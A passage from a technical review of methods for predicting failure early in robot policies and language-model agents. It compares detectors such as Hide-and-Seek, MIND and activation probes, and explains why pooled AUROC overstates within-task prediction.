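Park and colleagues object to SAFE's training labels for another reason, which they call label noise. If a robot grasps a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE labels the good grasp as a failure.

Labeling every step of a run with the run's final outcome adds noise for some uses of the score but not for others. Suppose ten runs pass through the same kind of grasp and three of them fail later. The best prediction from these labels is 0.3, which is the correct probability of failure at that point. But a detector meant to find the moment when something goes wrong should give the grasp a score near zero, because the failure happens later.

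Hide-and-Seek, the detector that Park and colleagues built, aims at that moment. For each pair of a failed and a successful run, its main training loss is

$$\max\left(0,\ m-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

where m is a margin. The loss requires the failed run to have a higher peak than the successful one, but leaves open when the peak occurs. A further term finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. The resulting alarms come near the start of failure as GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, marked it on the videos. A score that simply rises with time would also satisfy the main loss whenever failed runs last longer.

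Three of the studies tested SAFE-MLP with the same two policies on new LIBERO-10 tasks, so comparing them shows how much the measure matters. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Study | Measure | SAFE-MLP, OpenVLA | SAFE-MLP, π0 | New detector, OpenVLA | New detector, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
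| Gu and colleagues | AUROC at the length of the shortest run | 0.73 | 0.73 | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | AUROC in the first quarter | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Park and colleagues | Balanced accuracy over the run | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The studies also used different runs and held-out tasks, so only numbers within the same row are directly comparable. Hide-and-Seek uses internal features, yet it outperforms SAFE-MLP on new tasks. Poor transfer is therefore partly due to training, not only to the features encoding how the scene looks.

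On a real robot arm running π0.5, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on new cube tasks and 0.97 on new kitchen tasks, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for SAFE-MLP. These are the best real-robot results on new tasks among these detectors. An alarm counts as correct however late it comes in a failed run, so these scores don't measure early warning.

### Sparse features and the delay after onset

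In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built MIND, a failure detector that also describes what the policy represented when it failed. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several VLA models. They then gave a feature a name, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", if that description was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active.

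MIND records whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off. Its basic version uses a linear model to turn this record into a failure score. In failed runs, the model trains only on frames after the *onset* of failure. The onset is either the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which 90% of successful runs had reached a stage the failed run never reaches, whichever comes first. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames.

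The table compares MIND with a similar detector that uses all the activations. It also gives the median number of steps between onset and alarm, both for MIND and for a rule that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful runs. Spatial, Object and Goal are groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Policy and tasks | AUROC, MIND | AUROC, all activations | False alarms, MIND | False alarms, all activations | Delay, MIND | Delay, length rule |
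|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3% | 2% | 17 | 49 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 | 5% | 7% | 28 | 148 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% | 7% | 25 | 69 |
| π0.5, four tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 | 3% | 6% | 10 | 158 |

The two detectors are about equally accurate. For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues report half the false alarms, or about three of 88 successful runs instead of five. The main advantage of the sparse features is that an engineer can interpret them.

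MIND's alarms come well before those of the length rule, so it detects more than just long runs. But the alarms typically come after the onset, so MIND mostly detects failures that are already under way. Because the onset depends partly on a deadline, some of these failures are runs that have fallen behind schedule.

Some alarms come before the onset. The detector that uses all the activations raised 29% to 38% of its alarms early on the Spatial and Object tasks, compared with 7% to 21% for a MIND variant that combines three scores. Ahmed and colleagues consider MIND's lower share an advantage, because early alarms may be caused by incidental differences between runs. But an engineer would want an early alarm if it came from a real forecast. Comparing failed and successful runs that start from the same layout would help to distinguish real forecasts from responses to incidental differences.

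A more direct test of forecasting used only the opening frames of runs by LingBot-VLA, another robot policy. In this test, run length alone gives an AUROC of 0.50. MIND reached 0.72 on a bell-pressing task, where the arm stopped short of the bell in every failed run. It reached only 0.58 on a pot-lifting task. Most of those failures came after the robot had grasped the pot, so the opening frames contained little sign of them.

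On a physical robot, MIND's AUROC was 0.70 for placing a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and both intervals included chance. The best of several variants specified in advance reached 0.84 and 0.70. On the stove task it caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, with one false alarm in 8 successful runs. All 14 cup failures came from a single arrangement of the objects, so a detector might identify them from the arrangement alone.

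### After the alarm

An alarm prevents a failure only if it triggers an effective response. Gu and colleagues let every run continue to its end, and Ahmed and colleagues state that MIND offers no way to recover. MIND's explanations could in principle help to choose a response, such as retrying a missed grasp or repositioning a misplaced object. But a language model that read MIND's record correctly identified the type of only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

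Using the named features to steer a robot out of a failure may not be safe either. Forcing a feature to stay active usually moved OpenVLA's arm in the direction the feature was named for. But in π0.5, forcing the feature named for one direction made the arm move that way less often, even though the name correctly predicted the policy's normal movements.

Huang and colleagues did use alarms to intervene, but only during training. They used reinforcement learning to improve the GR00T policy on one simulated task, and ended runs early when ActProbe predicted failure with high confidence. The policy reached the standard method's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions. Part of that reduction came from restarting immediately after successful runs, which the standard method didn't do. They also retrained the detector at every update to keep up with the changing policy. Abandoning a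 run has almost no consequences in simulation, but a real robot may be holding a full cup when the alarm goes off.

Whether an alarm helps in deployment depends on the policy's failure rate as well as on the detector. Suppose the alarm catches 80% of failures and a recovery saves half of those runs. It also goes off in 15% of the runs that would have succeeded, and the interruption ruins a quarter of those. If the policy fails 20% of the time, the alarm saves 8 runs in 100 and ruins 3. If the policy fails only 5% of the time, the same alarm saves 2 runs in 100 and ruins between 3 and 4.

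## Detecting failure early in language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task in turns. It writes an action, such as a web search or a shell command, reads the result, and writes the next action. A failed run often wastes only computing time, and an engineer can usually stop the agent safely at any point, unlike a robot that may be holding an object. An alarm can therefore save computing time even if nobody knows how to rescue the run.

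### Stopping runs that will fail

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, report encouraging results for such an alarm. They tested three small language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two text environments. In TextCraft the agent makes an item by following recipes, and in WebShop it finds and buys a product that matches a request. Each model made 800 runs in each environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 tasks in TextCraft and four at each of 200 in WebShop.

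A separate linear probe for each of the first six turns uses the residual stream at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run will fail. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the AUROC was 0.86 after one turn. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, it was 0.59 after one turn and 0.90 after three.

A false alarm here destroys a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues therefore start from *recall*, the share of successful runs that survive. Each turn has a *gate*, which stops the run if the probe's score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they count how many successful calibration runs would pass the gate and calculate a lower bound on the true pass rate, with 95% confidence. If all n successful runs pass, the bound is

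$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If a gate passes all 60 of 60 successful runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on its pass rate is 0.951. Stopping one of them would lower the bound below 0.95, so a gate that has to pass 95% of successes can't stop any of the 60. With fewer than 59 successful runs, even passing all of them is too little evidence for that pass rate, and the gate stops nothing.

The successful runs lost at each gate can add up. Two gates that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same ones, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers gave each of the six gates six possible pass rates and tried all 46,656 combinations on a separate set of tasks. For a recall target of 90%, they kept the combination that saved the most tokens while passing at least 92% of successful runs. They then measured the savings on the remaining 60% of tasks, and repeated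 the procedure with 20 random splits.

The table gives the average percentage of generated tokens saved.

| Environment | Model | Best single gate, 90% recall | Six gates, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
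| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

In these results the probes also received a few facts about the agent's visible behaviour, such as how many tokens it had written and how many errors it had encountered, but these facts added nothing. With a 95% target on TextCraft, using Qwen-2.5-7B's activations alone saved 42.2% of tokens, compared with 24.8% using visible behaviour alone.

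Average recall stayed within 0.024 of its target, but individual splits could fall short. In a separate batch of 20 splits for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, recall was below the 90% target in four. For a formal guarantee, an engineer has to freeze the gates and test them on new successful runs. Even if all of those runs pass the gates, certifying 90% recall takes 29 of them, 98% takes 149 and 99% takes 299. These counts assume that the runs are independent. Several attempts at the same task are not, so 149 successful runs from 20 tasks support a weaker guarantee than the same number from 149 tasks.

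### A predictor that never sees the run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) argues that mixing easy and hard tasks can account for much of the high AUROC reported for agent monitors. In its example, the same agent attempted two programming tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. The agent solved the easy task nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor that doesn't look at any of the runs gives every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9.

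Ten runs failed and ten succeeded, which makes 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run. In 81 pairs, the failed run is from the hard task and the successful run is from the easy one, so the predictor orders them correctly. In one pair, the tasks are reversed, so it orders them incorrectly. In the other 18, both runs are from the same task, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it is exactly 0.5 within each task.

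Prediction errors divide in the same way. The TD errors in a run sum to the outcome minus the first value estimate, so with γ = 1

$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t \delta_t$$

If the values are right, the errors average zero from every starting point. The two terms on the right are then uncorrelated, and their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_0)\big) + \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_t \delta_t\Big)$$

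Half of the 20 Django runs succeed, so the outcome (1 or 0) has a variance of 0.25. The starting values, 0.9 and 0.1, are each 0.4 from their average, so their variance is 0.16. The errors account for the remaining 0.09. In the easy task, the errors within each run sum to +0.1 in nine runs and −0.9 in one, so the variance of these sums is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The hard task has the same variance, with the signs of the sums reversed.

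So 64% of the variance exists before the agent does anything, and 36% arises during the runs. A monitor has to pick up the second part to detect a run going wrong, but a predictor can reach an AUROC of 0.90 without picking up any of it.

In a large benchmark, pairs from the same task almost disappear from the calculation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write the AUROC over all runs, which they call *pooled*, as a weighted average:

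$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. In the Django example, w is 0.18. With 250 copies of each task, it would be about 0.0007, and it is almost the same in one of their real datasets, which has 500 tasks and ten attempts at each. If a monitor for that dataset improved from guessing to perfect within every task, while its comparisons across tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003.

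### What the run adds

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the within-task part using public datasets with repeated attempts at each task. One has 80,036 runs of three Llama 3 models in SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model edit code. Their predictor used visible behaviour, such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions. The last row of the table is for a predictor that uses only how often the same model fails the task.

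| Information | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Within-task AUROC improves as a run goes on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, it rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so short runs dropping out can't explain all of the improvement.

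In another dataset, with 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, while pooled AUROC was about 0.67. The strength of the agent may explain the difference between the datasets. Across 17 models in a third dataset, stronger models tended to have lower within-task AUROCs (rank correlation −0.66), with 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This is only an association, since the models differ in other ways too, but it is discouraging for monitoring the strongest agents.

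An agent's activations might still contain signs of failure that its behaviour doesn't show. One study tested this with two open models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. It fitted linear probes to four layers after one, three, five and ten turns to predict which attempts at the same task would fail. The mean within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Probes on the same activations could predict the length of the run (R² up to 0.98) and identify the code repository (AUROC up to 1.00), so the method could recover other information from them.

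For one of the models, three simple measures of run length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe at all four points, but their within-task AUROC was 0.50, which is chance. Run length is a nuisance variable here, and a probe can get a higher pooled AUROC by detecting it.

These results don't rule out a weak signal. For the model that averaged 0.513, the data were sufficient to reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53. The probes were also trained on many tasks at once, so recognising hard tasks improved their fit. A probe trained only to rank attempts at the same task might find more signal. The researchers trained such a ranker on visible behaviour in the SWE-agent runs, but it reached only 0.547 after five turns.

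Other groups' monitors did no better at the start of a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one, Automata, and matched its published pooled AUROC of about 0.80 on complete SWE-agent runs, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. On the Qwen3-Coder data, a released monitor, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had acted. Its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.5 at that point and 0.49 to 0.52 one step later.

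### Difficulty in the early-abort results

Ruan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 after one turn, but this figure pools runs from different tasks, and they report no within-task AUROC. They split the data by task, so they never tested a probe on a task it had trained on. A probe therefore can't score well by memorising which tasks fail, but it can still learn what hard tasks look like. For example, it could learn that the agent usually fails on items with long recipes. This rule would score well on new items because the evaluation compares runs of easy items with runs of hard ones.

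Some of the signal may still come from what happens during a run. The agents were small, and weak agents fail more predictably. More than a third of the runs ended within two turns, so a single turn could be a large part of a run. The AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop rose from 0.59 to 0.90 in two turns, although the request was in the prompt from the start. Even this rise could partly reflect the task, because the agent has seen search results by then, and a shop with no obvious match for the request would hinder every attempt.

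Ruan and colleagues could settle much of this with the runs they already have, since every task has four or eight attempts. They could also apply a probe before the agent's first action. If its AUROC on TextCraft were already close to 0.86, the first turn would have added almost nothing to the prediction.

Their method doesn't depend on the answer, because it is meant to save tokens, and a run on a hopeless task wastes tokens whether or not the agent has made a mistake yet. The probe also works on tasks that nobody has attempted, whereas a predictor based on failure rates needs a history of attempts.

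A monitor can save tokens and meet its recall target while keeping the agent from ever solving a hard task. Suppose an engineer applies a 90% recall target to the two Django tasks together and stops every run of the hard task after one turn. This keeps nine of the ten successes, exactly meeting the target, and saves nearly half the tokens if all runs would otherwise use about the same number. The target allows this because it counts successes on all tasks together. An engineer who wants as many different tasks solved as possible should count solved tasks instead.

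### When stopping a run pays

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to compare how many tasks different policies solve with a fixed number of tokens. At each step, the policy picks an unsolved task, and the replay draws one of that task's recorded runs, with its actual token count and outcome. One policy picks tasks by their estimated chance of success per token. Its initial estimates come from another model's results on the same tasks, and it updates them as it goes. With two million tokens, it solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for a policy that took the tasks in turn.

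Adding a monitor that could stop runs after five turns didn't help. In a test on 250 tasks, the average number solved fell by between 0.6 and 4.2, depending on the budget, but these differences were within the noise. In simulations of monitors with set levels of accuracy, stopping runs helped only once within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. On the Qwen3-Coder data, even a perfect monitor didn't help at ten million tokens, though it did at 25 million.

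A small calculation suggests why the requirement is so high. Suppose a full run uses 10 units of compute, and a monitor that acts after 2 units stops 60% of failing runs and 15% of successful ones.

| Task's success rate | Successes per 100 units, no monitor | Successes per 100 units, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The monitor helps a lot on hard tasks and very little on easy ones. A policy that picks tasks well uses a small budget on easy tasks and reaches the hard ones only when the budget is large. This fits the finding that a less accurate monitor is enough when the budget is larger.

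The thresholds of 0.84 and 0.93 are specific to this setting, where the policies knew each task's average cost in advance and the other model's success rates correlated strongly with the agent's own (r = 0.86). An engineer with entirely new tasks would have neither source of information, so choosing tasks well would be harder and a monitor might be more useful. Alarms raised later in an attempt may also work better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe FailFast–RestartSmart, a system trained by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, and it cut token use by 15% to 20% with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

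The replay and the early-abort study are compatible because they measure different things. Ruan and colleagues report how many tokens are saved at a given recall, but not what those tokens could achieve if spent elsewhere. A monitor could save 60% of the tokens on a fixed list of runs and still do worse than a policy that chose better tasks.

### Confidence during a long search

An agent's stated confidence can also be used, and reading it requires no access to activations. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Last Step Matters* on research questions that can take dozens of web searches. Five open-weight models attempted each of 646 questions eight times. At every step the researchers recorded the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100 and four measures based on token probabilities, such as perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to its own words.

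Halfway through a run, none of these signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. Using the lowest stated confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and combining all five signals did not improve on stated confidence alone.

These AUROCs are pooled across questions, so differences in difficulty could have raised them, yet they are still low. The halfway checkpoint is also set at half of each run's final length, so it can leak information about the outcome, as it could in the ActProbe tests. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested Automata a quarter of the way through each run, its pooled AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. A live monitor is therefore unlikely to do better than the figures for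 stated confidence suggest.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak signals to *path switching*, where an agent abandons one line of search for another. Low confidence in a line of search is weak evidence that the run will fail if the agent is about to abandon that line. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, they detected at least one switch in 87% of runs and an average of 8.5 switches per run.

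To check whether question difficulty explained this, they sorted the questions by how often one model, GLM-4.7, had answered them correctly. On hard questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it. On medium questions it rose from 0.54 to 0.82, and on easy ones from 0.57 to 0.77. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the final answer, which may explain some of the rise. Also, nobody can tell during a run which switch will be the last.

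The wording of the confidence question matters too. In the main experiments, models rated how likely their next step was to find something relevant. In two follow-up versions, a model estimated the probability that its current path would lead to the right answer. The value of the state differs from both because it includes the chance of succeeding after a switch. Suppose the current path has a 20% chance of success and, if it fails, the agent will try another with a 60% chance of success. The value is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, but an accurate estimate for the current path alone is 20%. All three versions gave weak early signals, but in none of them did a model estimate its overall chance of success, counting later paths.

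Early prediction was better in two other tests. In one, a second language model read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and looked for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. In the other, three models worked on command-line tasks, where actions leave lasting changes and agents switch paths less often. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through these tasks.

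Li and colleagues compared two ways of using an agent's confidence on research questions. One made the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped during a run. The other let it finish, then restarted it if its final confidence was below 90%. With similar numbers of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models and all three question sets tested.

### When a run's outcome is decided

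Early warnings may be weak because the early turns decide very little. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time. After five turns, half of its runs have a value of a, which is above one half, and the others have a value of 1 − a. A perfect monitor reads these values exactly. A failed run is in the low-value group with probability a, and a successful run is in the high-value group with probability a, so the monitor's within-task AUROC is

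$$a^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 2a(1-a) = a$$

If a is 0.6, no monitor can achieve an AUROC above 0.6, however well it reads the agent's activations. An AUROC of 0.84 would require the first five turns to move the chance of success to 84% in some runs and 16% in others.

*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that failures become visible late. Three language models read complete failed runs from five benchmarks and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns were rated highly relevant. On average, the first of these came 63% of the way through a run in AppWorld, where agents use apps through code, and 69% of the way through in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern. But the raters knew how each run had ended, so they may have picked the turn where the failure became obvious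 rather than an earlier choice that made it likely.

Baidya and colleagues used this pattern to build a monitor that uses final outcomes to learn which turns matter most. Its best accuracy was 77% in AppWorld and 95% in ALFWorld, about two percentage points above a version that treated all turns alike. These scores also pool results from different tasks.

Estimating the value after each step is a more direct way to find out when a run's outcome is decided. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, did this for agents based on Llama-2-7B. For each step, they averaged the final rewards of several sampled continuations, as Xu and colleagues did for paragraphs of mathematics. They labelled a step successful if its average was typical of known successful steps and higher than about 90% of known failing ones, and used the reverse rule for failing steps. They left all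 other steps unlabelled. They fitted a separate linear probe for each layer and each step.

In ALFWorld, the probes were right 95% of the time at step 2 and 60% to 90% of the time at later steps. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, accuracy was 83% to 100% on familiar tasks and 50% to 100% on new ones.

The test sets seem to have been very small. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which is what 20 examples per step would give. With 15 correct out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 51% to 91%. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) has a similar problem. It reports an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that detects when agents are stuck or going in circles, calculated from 35 examples with approximate labels.

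The ALFWorld probes were also most accurate at step 2, when the agent had read the task but done almost nothing. A probe that detects task difficulty would show this pattern, because later labels depend more on what has happened in the run. Kaur and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but no comparison of attempts at the same task. They also steered the ScienceWorld agent at step 3 by adding the direction from failing to successful activations, which raised its accuracy by 1.1%, or a few tasks out of several hundred.

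The sampled step values could be more useful than the probes. Researchers could pause many attempts at the same task after five turns and sample enough continuations from each to estimate its value well. The spread of those values would give the highest within-task AUROC any monitor could reach at that point. If that ceiling were 0.55, better probes would barely help, and engineers would have to wait longer before deciding whether to stop a run. If it were 0.9 while probes stayed near 0.51, the outcome would already be largely settled and the probes would be failing to detect it.
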